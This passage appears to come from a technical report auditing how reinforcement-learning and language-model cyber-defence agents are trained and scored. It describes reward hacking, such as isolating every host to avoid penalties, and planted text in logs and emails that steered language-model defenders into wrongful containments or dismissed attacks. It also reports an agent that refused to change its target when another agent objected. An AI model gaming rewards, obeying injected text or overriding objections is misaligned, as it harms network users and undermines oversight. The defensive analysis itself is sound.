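Masukawa and colleagues conclude that the defenders are brittle, meaning they fail when an attacker behaves differently from those they trained against. But a defender's score can also fall because the new attacker would do more damage to any defender. The organisation under attack suffers the same damage either way, but the remedy differs. A brittle defender needs more varied training. If the attacker is more damaging, the defender may need better alerts or more effective actions, and more training might achieve little.

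The cleanest way to separate the two is to train a second defender, by the same method, against the new attacker. Let D₀ be the original defender and A₀ the attacker it trained against, let A₁ be the new attacker and D₁ the defender trained against it, and let V(D, A) be the average score of defender D against attacker A. The fall in the original defender's score is then

V(D₀, A₀) − V(D₀, A₁) = [V(D₀, A₀) − V(D₁, A₁)] + [V(D₁, A₁) − V(D₀, A₁)]

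The first bracket is the extra damage the new attacker does even to a defender prepared for it. The second is the extra damage caused by being unprepared, which measures brittleness.

Rice and colleagues came close to running this experiment with KEEP. They continued training the released policy against the harsher attacker in three separate runs and compared the results with the original. The runs improved the average score by 72, 109 and 26 points, a mean of about 69. Under the formula, about 859 of the 928 points KEEP lost would therefore be due to the harsher attacker and only 69 to brittleness.

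That probably understates the brittleness. The three runs started from the released policy and may have kept some of its behaviour, and continued training was unreliable in general. When Rice and colleagues continued training against the attacker that puts 32% of the weight on hosts with root access, two of the three runs ended up worse than the policy they started from. Training from scratch against the harsher attacker would be a better test.

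Two easier controls can narrow the possibilities. One is a defender that is always given the attacker's location. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule of this kind, and the gains they report for their supervised defenders imply that it scores about −275 against the harsher attacker. This is worse than KEEP's normal score of −187, which suggests that the attacker really is harsher. But it is about 840 points better than KEEP's score against the same attacker, so much of KEEP's loss was avoidable in principle. It is unclear how much of that loss KEEP itself could have avoided, because it relies on unreliable alerts, so the 840-point gap reflects both brittleness and poor information.

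The other control is to try attackers that are unfamiliar but not especially harsh. KEEP also faced eight scripted attackers from Trident. Against seven of them it lost fewer points than against the stock attacker, scoring between −98.52 and −165.87, and against the eighth its score fell only to −205.66. Unfamiliarity alone is evidently not enough to make an attacker dangerous to KEEP. These attackers may be too weak to expose some brittleness, which an auditor could check by running a do-nothing defender against each one.

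The simple defenders make the CAGE 2 results convincing. If RandomMeander were just a harsher attacker, the rule that uses Restore should have done worse against it, but the rule did better while five of the six trained defenders did worse. The do-nothing defender is weaker evidence because RandomMeander's advantage over Meander is that it can return to hosts it has lost, and a defender that does nothing never takes a host away from it. A simple defender is an informative control only if it does whatever the new attacker is designed to overcome.

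For CAGE 2, there is good evidence that trained defenders depended on the scripts and on the identities of particular hosts. For KEEP, a harsher attacker is the more likely explanation, though no one has yet run the experiment that would settle it. Trident's average loss shows how badly the four defenders can do, but telling the explanations apart would require scores for simple defenders, or for defenders trained against the same attackers.

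## Checking what the reward pays for

KEEP's score fell from −187 to −1,116 under a harsher attacker. That score is a sum of penalties, and CAGE 4's designers chose the size of each one. Different penalties would have given the same events a different score, and might have produced a different defender. An auditor therefore has to list the penalties, check which events carry the same one, and find out how much each penalty contributes to a published score.

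### The price lists of CAGE 2 and CAGE 4

The formula that Kiely and colleagues give for CAGE 2 amounts to four prices, which apply at every step:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Attacker has root access on a user machine or operational host, except User0 | −0.1 for each |
| Attacker has root access on a server | −1 for each |
| Defender uses Restore | −1 |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server | −10 |

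Suppose the attacker has root access on three user machines besides User0. The step scores −0.3 if the defender only monitors, and −0.2 − 1 = −1.2 if it restores one of the three. If the attacker also holds Ent2 and the operational server, and disrupts that server while the defender monitors, the step scores −0.3 − 2 − 10 = −12.3.

Restoring a user machine incurs a penalty of 1 point and avoids a penalty of 0.1 points per step, so it takes ten steps to break even, unless the attacker would have used the machine to spread. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) point out this equivalence and several others in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. For example, root access on an enterprise server carries the same penalty as root access on the operational server, although only the latter lets the attacker stop the factory.

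In CAGE 4, the points depend on the zone and the phase of the mission. Each cell below gives the points for Phase 1 (planning), Phase 2A (a mission in deployed network A) and Phase 2B (a mission in network B), as listed in TTCP's README.

| Zone | User's local work fails | User can't reach a service | "Red impact/access" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | −1 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −1 | −3 / −3 / −3 |
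| Contractor | 0 / 0 / 0 | −5 / 0 / 0 | −5 / 0 / 0 |
| Restricted A | −1 / −2 / −1 | −3 / −1 / −3 | −1 / −3 / −3 |
| Operational A | −1 / −10 / −1 | −1 / 0 / −1 | −1 / −10 / −1 |
| Restricted B | −1 / −1 / −2 | −3 / −1 / −1 | −1 / −1 / −3 |
| Operational B | −1 / −1 / −10 | −1 / −1 / 0 | −1 / −1 / −10 |

The last column seems to cover both the attacker's Impact command and users who contact a compromised service. If so, the team loses no points while an intruder quietly holds a host, whereas in CAGE 2 it loses points at every step. The penalties also differ between the two deployed networks. The team loses three points when a user in Restricted Zone A can't reach a service during mission B, but one point for the same failure in Restricted Zone B during mission A. The README doesn't explain this difference, so it needs a row on the audit sheet.

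*Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) reprints these tables with the same three kinds of penalty, so anyone who works from that copy will also miss the penalty for Restore.

### A fixed price and a price that depends on users

CAGE 2 deducts one point for each Restore, which assumes that every rebuild does the same harm. CAGE 4 also deducts points for the work that users lose during the rebuild. The next table applies both rules to four rebuilds, assuming that the machine is unavailable for all five ticks of the Restore and that each failed attempt by a user counts once. The CAGE 4 column includes the deduction for the Restore itself.

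| Machine restored | Failed attempts by users | CAGE 2 rule | CAGE 4 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation whose user is resting | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Headquarters workstation in use | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Server in Restricted Zone A, Phase 1, with users in the same zone | 8 | −1 | −25 |
| Workstation in Operational Zone A during mission A | 3 | −1 | −31 |

Under the CAGE 4 rule, the last rebuild is worthwhile only if it prevents at least four ten-point losses. A defender can learn this because its observation includes the mission phase. Under the CAGE 2 rule, it would rebuild all four machines equally readily.

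The user-based rule assumes that an hour of mission work matters ten times as much as an hour of office work. An organisation would have to replace that ratio with its own, and ideally replace the downtimes with ones measured on an emulated network. CAGE 4 also counts some downtime twice, once in the Restore penalty and again in the users' failed attempts.

### The Restore charge as a share of the score

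Rice and colleagues counted the Restores that each reference defender sent per episode against the stock attacker. Each Restore takes one point off the score, so the count equals the points deducted for Restores, and the rest of the score comes from everything else the reward measures.

| Points lost per episode | KEEP | H-MARL Expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore charge | 77.46 | 37.20 | 40.26 |
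| Everything else | 109.86 | 99.23 | 10.63 |
| Total | 187.32 | 136.43 | 50.89 |

The charge makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. It accounts for about four-fifths of the gap between their losses, so most of that gap is not evidence that H-MARL Expert keeps intruders out better. The remaining 10.63 points are hard to interpret because two runs of the same KEEP policy on the same networks differed by as much as 14.9 points.

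This is bookkeeping, as Rice and colleagues stress, and doesn't explain why KEEP restores twice as often. KEEP might react to more false alerts, or fail to prevent intrusions that H-MARL Expert stops earlier. Halving its Restores wouldn't gain KEEP 40 points, because some of them prevent larger losses. The charge also leaves out the work that users lose during a rebuild, which falls under "everything else".

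The Restore penalty's share of the total loss also depends on the attacker. Against the harsher attacker, KEEP used Restore about 74 times per episode and H-MARL Expert about 41 times, close to their usual numbers, but their other losses grew so much that the penalty's share fell to 6.6% for KEEP and 4.9% for H-MARL Expert.

### Dense and sparse rewards

CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 both use dense rewards, which give the defender feedback on many kinds of event at almost every step. A sparse reward responds only to a few outcomes, such as a completely clean network. Dense rewards usually make learning faster, but every price in them is a judgement that may be wrong. Bates and colleagues tested whether defenders do better without those judgements, using five rewards:

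| Reward | In Yawning Titan | In MiniCAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | +1 if no node is compromised | +1 if no host is compromised and the attacker is still in the user subnet |
| Sparse negative | −1 if every node is compromised | −1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server |
| Sparse positive-negative | Both of the above | Both of the above |
| Dense negative | −1 per compromised node | Not used |
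| Complex dense | −1 per compromised node, −0.5 per Restore, −0.25 per decoy, −0.1 for doing nothing | CAGE 2's own reward |

The Yawning Titan experiments used chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 nodes. The attacker enters at a fixed node, attacks in 90% of steps and never fails. The defender can scan, restore a node or, in the extended version, place a decoy. The experiments varied who moves first, including a random order in which the attacker sometimes acts twice in a row. The experiments in MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of CAGE 2, used the B-line attacker. For each combination, 25 defenders were trained, and each was evaluated over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

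Defenders trained on different rewards need a common yardstick. Bates and colleagues used what they call the ground-truth score:

score at step t = max(m_intra, m_end)

Here m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step, and m_end is the number at its end. Lower scores are better. If the attacker takes a third node and the defender then restores one, two nodes are compromised at the end of the step, but the score is 3. An ordinary reward, calculated at the end, would miss the third node.

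The Yawning Titan results with decoys, averaged over all three orders of moves, strongly favour two of the sparse rewards:

| Reward | Compromised nodes, all network sizes | Average of the worst 5% | Compromised nodes, 50-node network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 9.75 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 26.76 |
| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 6.58 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | 17.78 |
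| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 16.06 |

With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first, all 25 defenders trained on each of the two best rewards reached the optimum of 0.9 compromised nodes, and none of those trained on a dense reward did. The task was much harder when the order of moves was random. Defenders trained on the best reward then left 18 of the 50 nodes compromised on average, against 31 or 32 for those trained on dense rewards. The sparse negative reward did badly because a defender that improves sees fewer disasters, and so has less to learn from. In a test on ten nodes, Bates and colleagues shifted the sparse positive reward to 0 and −1, and the dense one to positive numbers. The rankings hardly changed, so the sparse reward's advantage doesn't come from using positive numbers.

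MiniCAGE gives a more mixed picture:

| Average over 100-step episodes | Sparse positive | CAGE 2's own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised hosts per step | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| The same, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.02 |
| Times the attacker gained root access on enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 21.80 |
| Times it gained root access on the operational server | 0.33 | 8.12 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 0.03 |
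| Restores | 66.33 | 85.58 |

The sparse reward kept the attacker mostly on user machines, where a security team would prefer it. But the average improvement was about a tenth of a host, the worst cases were worse, and the attacker stopped the factory about nine times as often. The combined reward led to even more disruptions, 2.56 per episode, although it explicitly penalises them.

Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly, even without a penalty for them. The MiniCAGE result supports this only weakly, since the agents still made 66 rebuilds in 100 steps. In Yawning Titan, the result depends on who moves first. When the defender moved first, the sparse positive reward produced less than one Restore per episode and 99 decoys. When the attacker moved first, it produced a Restore in all 100 steps, compared with 81 under the complex dense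 reward. The ground-truth score doesn't reflect this difference because it excludes the effects of the defender's actions on users.

The dense baseline in MiniCAGE was also weak. It lost about 99 points per episode under CAGE 2's own reward, mostly for Restores. Against the same attacker over the same number of steps, the best competition entry lost fewer than 12 points, so it can't have used more than 11 Restores per episode on average. The weakest entry that Kiely and colleagues list lost between 51 and 57. Bates and colleagues, who used standard training settings without tuning them, suggest that CAGE 2's reward may favour sacrificing the enterprise hosts to keep the attacker stuck near its target. The competition scores are evidence against this, because they show that much better policies exist under the same reward. More likely, the penalties make it easy for an agent to settle into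 a poor policy.

### Episodes that start clean

Bates and colleagues note that attackers in the simulators take turns and don't adapt. They also note that their score needs the true state of the network, which nobody has in production, and that they tried only some of the possible algorithms and dense rewards. The most important limit for an auditor is that every episode begins with a clean or nearly clean network.

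Learning from a sparse positive reward depends on the network starting clean. The defender then earns a point at the first step and learns by trying to keep earning points. If the attacker already held ten of 50 nodes at the start, the defender would earn nothing until all ten were clean at once, even if it had restored nine. With the attacker striking in 90% of steps, an untrained defender that picks nodes at random would hardly ever earn a reward.

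An organisation that installs a defender may already have an intruder. Hicks and colleagues also recommend sparse rewards, which they say are feasible because episodes start uncompromised. Their paper cites this line of work and shares two of its authors, so it isn't independent support. An auditor can test the assumption of an uncompromised start by beginning some episodes with the attacker established on several hosts and measuring how long the trained defender takes to clear them.

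### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted. In network defence, the simplest way is to stop the network from working. The Isolate command that Tholl and colleagues added to CAGE 2 may allow this. If its penalty applies only once, a defender could disconnect all 11 ordinary hosts (four user machines, three enterprise servers and four operational machines) for

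4 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 points

No attack on them could then succeed. The factory would be offline for the rest of the episode, and the defender would incur the penalty of four Restores. Nobody has reported a defender that does this, but those penalties do not discourage it.

The average reward can't expose such a policy, because the hack is what makes the average high. Hicks and colleagues cite Goodhart's law here: a measure that becomes the target of optimisation stops being a reliable measure. Even without a hack, very different policies can share a score. Leaving user machines aside, each of these CAGE 2 episodes scores −20:

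- The defender carries out 20 Restores and the attacker never gains root access on a server.
- The defender does nothing while the attacker holds one enterprise server for 20 steps.
- The attacker holds an enterprise server for nine steps, and in the last of them also takes the operational server and disrupts it.

The first organisation has had 20 rebuilds, the second may have lost its data, and the third has had its factory stopped. To tell them apart, Hicks and colleagues recommend measuring events on the network, such as which hosts the attacker reaches, and where and how often the defender acts. For a hack like the one above, the auditor also needs the share of time each service was available to its users.

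### Reporting harms separately and varying their weights

Reinforcement learning needs a single number to train on, so any reward, including a sparse one, has to trade one harm against another. Under the sparse positive reward, one infected workstation counts as much as the loss of the whole network, and Restores carry no penalty. Evaluation doesn't need a single number, so it can report intrusions, disruptions, lost work and Restores separately, then check whether its conclusion holds under different weights.

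If each Restore carries a penalty of w points, then by the figures from Rice and colleagues, KEEP loses an average of 109.86 + 77.46w points per episode and H-MARL Expert loses 99.23 + 37.20w. H-MARL Expert has the better average whenever w is zero or more, and its lead grows as w increases.

Their supervision experiment gives a less stable result. Against the stock attacker, the script that sent its orders to KEEP immediately, with pauses between them, lowered the score by 12.8 points, though a difference of that size could be chance. The charges, including those for dropped Restores, rose by 36.9 points, while everything else improved by 24.0. The script's net effect is therefore about

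24.0 − 36.9w

which is positive whenever a Restore costs less than about 0.65 points. Whether this supervisor helps or harms therefore depends on the price.

Recalculating a score in this way doesn't show what a defender would have learned under different penalties. Finding that out requires retraining it. Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, modified CAGE 2 to output two rewards at every step, the altered one for training and the original for comparison. Their results were inconclusive, but the method suits an audit. An auditor can ask the organisation for the lowest and highest penalty it would accept for an hour's downtime on each kind of machine, train one defender at each end of the range, and compare how often each rebuilds a machine that somebody is using.

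## Predicting unsafe behaviour from a simplification

An audit of the actions, observations, attackers and reward can find dozens of simplifications, too many to test on an emulated network, so the auditor has to predict which ones could cause harm. *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) gives the extreme example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems, which it could achieve by turning them all off. An auditor can predict this danger without running the experiment. Because the reward leaves out users, shutting down machines carries no penalty, and the agent may learn to do it. On a real network, people need those machines.

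The same reasoning works for less obvious cases if the auditor writes it out as a chain:

1. The simplification, taken from the audit sheet.
2. The behaviour that it makes profitable in training.
3. The habit that a defender would learn as a result.
4. The condition on the target network that would make the habit harmful.
5. A test that would reveal the habit.

A prediction fails if any link in its reasoning fails, so each link needs its own evidence. Simulator evidence supports some links, evidence from an emulated network supports a few, and the rest are inferences.

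### When a reset is worth its cost

Many of the chains depend on how sure a defender should be before it disrupts a machine. Let p be the probability that a host is compromised, L the loss that a reset would avoid if it is, and c the cost of the reset, which the organisation bears either way. Doing nothing costs pL on average and resetting costs c, so a reset pays when

p × L > c, or equivalently p > c / L

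Suppose, for illustration, that leaving a compromised host alone does 50 units of harm (L = 50) and resetting a host does 1 (c = 1). The defender should then reset any host that is more than 2% likely to be compromised. If a reset does 25 units of harm because people are using the machine, the defender should wait until the probability passes 50%. A defender trained with c = 1 and then moved to the second network would, on average, do more harm than good when it reset a host with a probability between 2% and 50%. A neural network doesn't calculate this probability, but training favours actions with a higher expected reward, so a well-trained policy behaves roughly as if it did.

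The penalty also affects whether the defender investigates. Suppose p = 0.28, about the share of remembered alerts that were correct in CAGE 4, and that an inspection always gives the right answer but lowers the reward by k, including the effect of any damage done during the delay.

| Response | Average cost if c = 1 | Average cost if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 14 | 14 |
| Reset at once | 1 | 25 |
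| Inspect, then reset only if compromised | 0.28 + k | 7 + k |

When the penalty for resetting is low, inspecting is the best choice only if k is below 0.72. When the penalty is high, it is best whenever k is below 7. An environment with a low reset penalty therefore teaches a defender to reset too often and to skip the inspection that would have prevented the mistake.

### Six predicted harms

In the table below, S marks a link shown in a simulator or following directly from its rules, E marks a link shown on an emulated network, and I marks an inference.

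| Simplification | What pays in training | Habit | Condition and harm | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reset costs one point on any host | Resetting on weak evidence (S) | Resets hosts when a milder command would do (S) | Users cause false alerts, and the defender disables machines they need (E) | Run a day with users and no attacker, and count the healthy machines disabled |
| Only attacks raise alerts | Acting on alerts without checking them (I) | Treats every alert as proof (I) | An intruder triggers alerts on a vital server, and the defender shuts it down (I) | Trigger alerts on a healthy server |
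| The attacker acts whenever it can | Reacting to recent activity (I) | Treats a quiet host as clean (I) | An intruder waits for weeks and keeps its access (I) | Make the attacker pause, and measure how long it holds each host |
| Decoys are free and safe on any host | Placing decoys on production machines (S) | Places them whenever nothing else is happening (S) | A flaw in the decoy exposes the machine, or the decoy disrupts a real service (I) | Attack the decoys on copies of production machines |
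| Episodes end after a fixed number of steps | Ignoring harm that comes later (S) | Leaves quiet footholds alone (I) | An intruder uses a foothold months later (I) | Let the attacker strike only after a training episode would have ended |
| A Restore on a valid host never fails at random | Never checking that it worked (S) | Assumes that commands have run (I) | A command gets lost (E), and the intruder stays (S) | Silently discard one command in 20 |

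### Cheap resets and needless outages

This chain has the best evidence. Claypoole and colleagues saw CAGE 2 defenders use Restore as soon as the attacker reached an enterprise host, often when the attacker had only user-level access. There is some doubt about how many of these resets were unnecessary, because it is disputed who moves first in CAGE 2.

The defender in *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) controls virtual machines running real software, where isolating a host cuts it off from its users and rebooting it ends their sessions. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that false alerts from simulated users led trained defenders to disable more machines on an emulated network. Those defenders had trained in another simulator, which did penalise downtime. The result supports the last step of the argument,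 but it doesn't show that CAGE 2's penalty would produce the same behaviour.

### Alerts that an intruder can trigger

If a defender resets every host named in an alert, an attacker can cause outages by triggering alerts. CAGE 4's rules suggest this would take little effort. A fast scan lasts one tick and raises an alert 75% of the time, so the attacker needs 1.33 ticks of scanning per alert on average. Each reset then takes a machine offline and occupies the defender for five ticks. By scanning about 27% of the time, the attacker could keep the defender permanently busy resetting healthy machines and use the remaining time for a real attack. CAGE 4's stock attacker never tries this, so a defender's score doesn't show whether the tactic would work against it.

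Earlier experiments support parts of the chain. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019) trained defenders on an emulated network of 100 nodes. The defenders could isolate nodes or move a critical server. An attacker that knew only a third to a half of the nodes could still corrupt the defenders' training by falsifying a few readings of which nodes were compromised. But it had to tamper with the readings directly, whereas an intruder who sets off real alerts only has to use the network.

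Nyberg and colleagues suspect that their attacker provoked alerts by accident. One version kept scanning client machines that it could not capture. The scans raised alerts much as ordinary users did, and the defender could do little except block the clients' connections, which reduced availability. An attacker that did this on purpose would presumably choose the machines whose disconnection would reduce availability most.

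### Slow intruders

The evidence for this chain is weak, and one result counts against it. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, a team of defenders based on KEEP faced several CAGE 4 attackers, including a stealthy one that used only quiet scans. The team's score changed little across attackers. However, each experiment had only two episodes, and the stealthy attacker still acted at every opportunity.

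The usual score would be misleading in a test with an attacker that pauses. Such an attacker does less damage in 500 steps, so the defender could score better while finding fewer intrusions. The auditor should instead measure how long the attacker keeps control of each host, and compare the result with that of a defender trained against attackers that pause. If both defenders miss the intruder, the cause may be poor alerts rather than the training.

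### Decoys on production machines

Decoys work very well in CAGE 2, where placing one carries no penalty and an attack on one can't damage the host. Claypoole and colleagues studied two defenders, one of which usually placed a decoy when it wasn't responding to a successful exploit. They point out that organisations commonly put decoys on dedicated hosts, so that an attack on a decoy can't affect a working system. Real decoys also use computing power and administrators' time, and a skilled attacker may recognise them.

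In the Cyberwheel experiments of *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, each decoy is a separate host, but the defender in *FOE-Dreamer* puts decoys on the machine it is protecting. It can start a fake remote-login service with weak passwords, or plant a fake program that seems to offer an intruder higher privileges. A policy with the habit learned in CAGE 2 could therefore use similar commands on real software. Whether this would do harm depends on how well the decoy is separated from the rest of the machine, which CAGE 2 doesn't model.

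### Harm after the end of the episode

Hicks and colleagues warn that fixed episodes bias agents towards short-term wins. The discount factor γ has a similar effect within an episode. If a loss L is d steps away, a reset now seems worthwhile only when

p × γᵈ × L > c

With γ = 0.99, L = 50 and c = 1, a loss 500 steps away counts for only 0.33 points, so even a defender certain of the loss would not give up one point now to prevent it. The same applies to any loss more than about 389 steps away. Putting off the reset is safe if the defender gets another chance before the damage occurs, but dangerous if the intruder gives no further sign until then.

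Le and Stadler set γ to 1 for CAGE 2, which removes the discount, but losses after the last step still don't count. In CAGE 2, resetting a user machine can take ten steps to prevent as much loss as it causes, so a defender that knew fewer steps were left might leave the intruder there. CAGE 2's standard observation doesn't include a clock, so a policy that sees only this observation can't learn to defend less near the end of an episode. An auditor should check for a clock before predicting this behaviour.

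### Commands that did not run

CAGE 4 silently drops commands sent to a busy defender, but a defender could learn not to check whether its commands worked even without that fault. If its resets always work, it has nothing to gain from confirming them. On Nyberg and colleagues' emulated network, some machines that the defender had disabled later reappeared in alerts, partly because commands had got lost in traffic. The test software treated a command as effective as soon as the defender sent it, and removed the disabled machine from the defender's database. A test on real software can therefore share the simulator's assumption that commands always work.

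### Language-model defenders

A language-model defender reads the observation as text and chooses a command, usually without any training in the environment. Without that training, it can't have learned bad habits from CAGE's reward, so the chains above don't apply directly. Its habits come from its general training and the wording of its prompt, but the environment's simplifications still affect its score.

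In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, researchers replaced all five CAGE 4 defenders with the small model GPT-4o-mini. The team scored −2,547 on average across the attackers, compared with −493 for the team based on KEEP. Against an attacker that focused on disrupting services, the language models scored worse than having no defenders.

Part of the difference came from how the researchers presented the environment. The observation showed when the model's last action was still in progress, but the prompt did not list Sleep as an option, so the model kept issuing commands while earlier ones ran. The researchers think that adding Sleep could improve the result. The prompt's wording also affected the model's behaviour. The model assumed that Remove disconnected the host until the prompt defined the action. The prompt also explained that Restore disrupts users, and a stronger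 model, o3-mini, then avoided Restore. This is the opposite of the habit predicted for defenders trained with resets that carry little penalty.

These models are old by now, and *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, reports that a defender based only on a language model matches the strongest reinforcement learning entry in CAGE 2 without retraining. But a matching score doesn't show whether a model disrupts healthy machines, because CAGE 2 scoring barely penalises disrupting them.

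*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) measured wrongful containment directly. A model investigates a simulated incident through logs, alerts and emails, and can isolate hosts, block domains and reset user accounts. Four models each played 40 episodes of up to 15 steps.

| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a wrongful containment | Containments preceded by trusted evidence about the target | Average reward |
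|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 3.07 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 54.2% | 3.45 |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 42.9% | 2.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 39.2% | 2.37 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they often acted against innocent targets as well. They made about 0.43 wrongful containments for each correct one, so roughly three in ten were wrong. The prompt listed every containment tool with examples, which may have made the models more likely to use them.

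The model with the fewest wrongful containments also had the lowest reward, and the threshold helps to explain why. OpenSec gives one point for a correct containment and deducts half a point for a wrongful one. Ignoring its other terms, containment pays when

p > 0.5 × (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one third. The penalties are also capped, so after enough mistakes, further ones are free. Barnes warns that cheap wrong actions would make indiscriminate containment the best policy, and accepts that the reward alone can't show whether a model is ready for deployment.

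OpenSec also tests whether an attacker can provoke a containment. Its simulated emails and logs contain planted text, some of it written to fit the incident. When the text fit the incident, the models acted on names from it in 15% to 25% of cases. This is some evidence, from a simulator, that an attacker can get a language-model defender to act against healthy machines.

A language model can also miss real attacks. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) modelled a large company's network on Google's published infrastructure and had a language model sort alerts before analysts saw them. The model dismissed 90% of the false positives it was shown, but also 31% to 44% of the attacks. Cover stories written into fields the attacker controlled made it dismiss more attacks.

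*SecRespond* (2026) found that language models also struggle to detect silent intrusions. It gave 23 models a disk snapshot of a compromised machine, with alerts and scan results, in each of ten scenarios. The models reliably found the problems that alerts exposed, but none achieved complete detection and repair in any scenario. Their difficulty with silent intrusions did not come from training against a scripted attacker, so training against more varied attackers may not be enough to fix the same weakness in other defenders.

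### Approval steps, protected hosts and rate limits

An organisation is unlikely to connect any of these defenders to its network without restrictions. It could require human approval before a reset, list hosts that the defender may never touch, and limit the number of machines it can disable in an hour. If the defender could reset five machines an hour and each took an hour to rebuild, even a very bad policy could keep only about five offline at once. Such restrictions are a strong objection to the predictions about needless outages, because they work without fixing the policy.

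*PocketAgents* (2026) uses restrictions like these. Language models investigate and write reports, and a separate file limits what a report may request. A recommendation to block a suspicious host has no effect until it specifies the action, the target and the scope. Lohn and colleagues suggest granting more autonomy for simple actions whose errors do little damage and less for complex or risky ones. They also note that a defender loses its speed advantage if it waits for approval at every step. Fixed rules can instead decide which cases need a human. Canale sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its reported confidence was at least 0.9. Under these rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it decided on in three simulated runs, but it dismissed four attacks in three new runs.

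Stricter limits also block correct actions. Suppose a stricter confidence requirement prevents one wrongful containment a day but also two correct ones. The requirement is worthwhile only if a wrongful containment does more than twice as much harm as a correct one prevents, unless human reviewers handle the blocked cases in time.

A 2024 outage shows why restrictions on automated responses matter even when no learning is involved. On 30 July, a flood of malicious traffic hit Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, and set off its automatic protection. The Stack quotes Microsoft's initial finding that an error in how its defences were implemented amplified the attack's impact. Customers had problems for nearly eight hours, and ABC News' *Microsoft says that a cyberattack triggered the hours-long outage impacting Azure customers* mentions stalled Outlook email and trouble ordering through the Starbucks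 app. The case involved traffic protection, not the resetting of hosts, so it is weak evidence of how often a learned defender would cause an outage. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) warns more generally that platforms that automate security responses may seriously disrupt services if they act against normal activity. It advises organisations to keep adjusting and testing these platforms as the network and the threats change.

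Limits on what a defender may do can't make it act when it should. A policy that ignores a quiet foothold never triggers an approval request or a rate limit, so these limits don't prevent the harms predicted from scripted attackers and fixed episodes. Limits also don't ensure that permitted actions work. *COHORT* (2026) describes a system that tests defensive changes on an emulated copy of a network and rejects any that break legitimate connections. Some changes pass this check but are still useless, for instance because a firewall rule is in the wrong place or blocks something the attacker doesn't use.

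A reviewer helps only if an objection can stop the action. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an exercise in which one language-model agent contained the wrong host. Another agent identified the right host and objected, but the first refused to change the target. A human who can block the action would be a better safeguard, although one who sees only the defending agent's summary may miss the same mistake.

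Attackers can also exploit the limits. A host that the defender is not allowed to reset is a good place to hide. If the defender can make only five resets an hour, an intruder can use them up with five false alarms and then attack. These are inferences, but an auditor can check them by repeating the tests in the table with the safeguards on, against an attacker that knows the protected hosts and the hourly limit.

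## Testing trained defenders on emulated networks

The harm from a defender's habit of disabling healthy machines shows up only on a network where innocent activity raises alerts and the score counts lost availability. The cyber-range study by Nyberg and colleagues, which supplied some of the evidence on false alerts, meets both conditions. The researchers trained defenders in a simulator, then tested them in 134 two-hour episodes of protecting a network of 37 virtual machines from an automated attacker. They know of no earlier test with as large a network or as long an episode.

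### The network, the attacker and the defenders

The ADS-24 network runs on Crate, the Swedish Defence Research Agency's cyber range. It represents an organisation that tracks maintenance, buys spare parts and pays salaries. A shared firewall connects its four subnets, one of which holds monitoring equipment that neither side may touch. In half of the conditions, simulated users exchange emails, open files and use remote desktops on a schedule. A simulated administrator occasionally logs in to other machines and runs commands, which can look much like an intrusion.

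The attacker is Lore, a tool that picks its next move using both learned models and hand-written rules. Its exploits run against real software and can fail. The guided version targets only machines on the fastest route to the payroll server. The exploratory version chooses targets more randomly and has more actions available. Both versions start from a log server that the defender cannot see or disable.

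Crate was too slow for training because of the delay in carrying out actions and collecting data, according to *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026). At one decision every 30 seconds, the two million training steps would have taken nearly two years. The team therefore trained the defenders in its own simulator, varying the attacker, its entry point and the network layout between episodes. Like KEEP, each trained defender represents the network as a graph. Its input includes the machines' types and connections, but not their names.

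Four automated defenders took part in the test:

- The hand-written rule answers every reported attack on a machine with the matching response.
- The noise-free agent trained with perfect alerts.
- The noise-trained agent trained with a 1% chance of a false report and a 1% chance of a missed one for each possible attack step.
- The idle defender does nothing.

In the simulator, the hand-written rule had done best when alerts were perfect, and one of the trained agents when they were noisy.

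### From an alert to a command

On the range, a defender's decision takes five steps:

1. Every 30 seconds, the test software asks the security monitor Wazuh for new alerts.
2. A hand-made table translates alerts into attack steps, such as an attempt to connect to an application. It covers 11 kinds of step, and each alert has to identify a machine, user or address.
3. The software adds the attack step to a database of machines, connections and past events.
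4. If the database has changed, the defender chooses one action or waits.
5. The software passes the command to Wazuh, which runs it.

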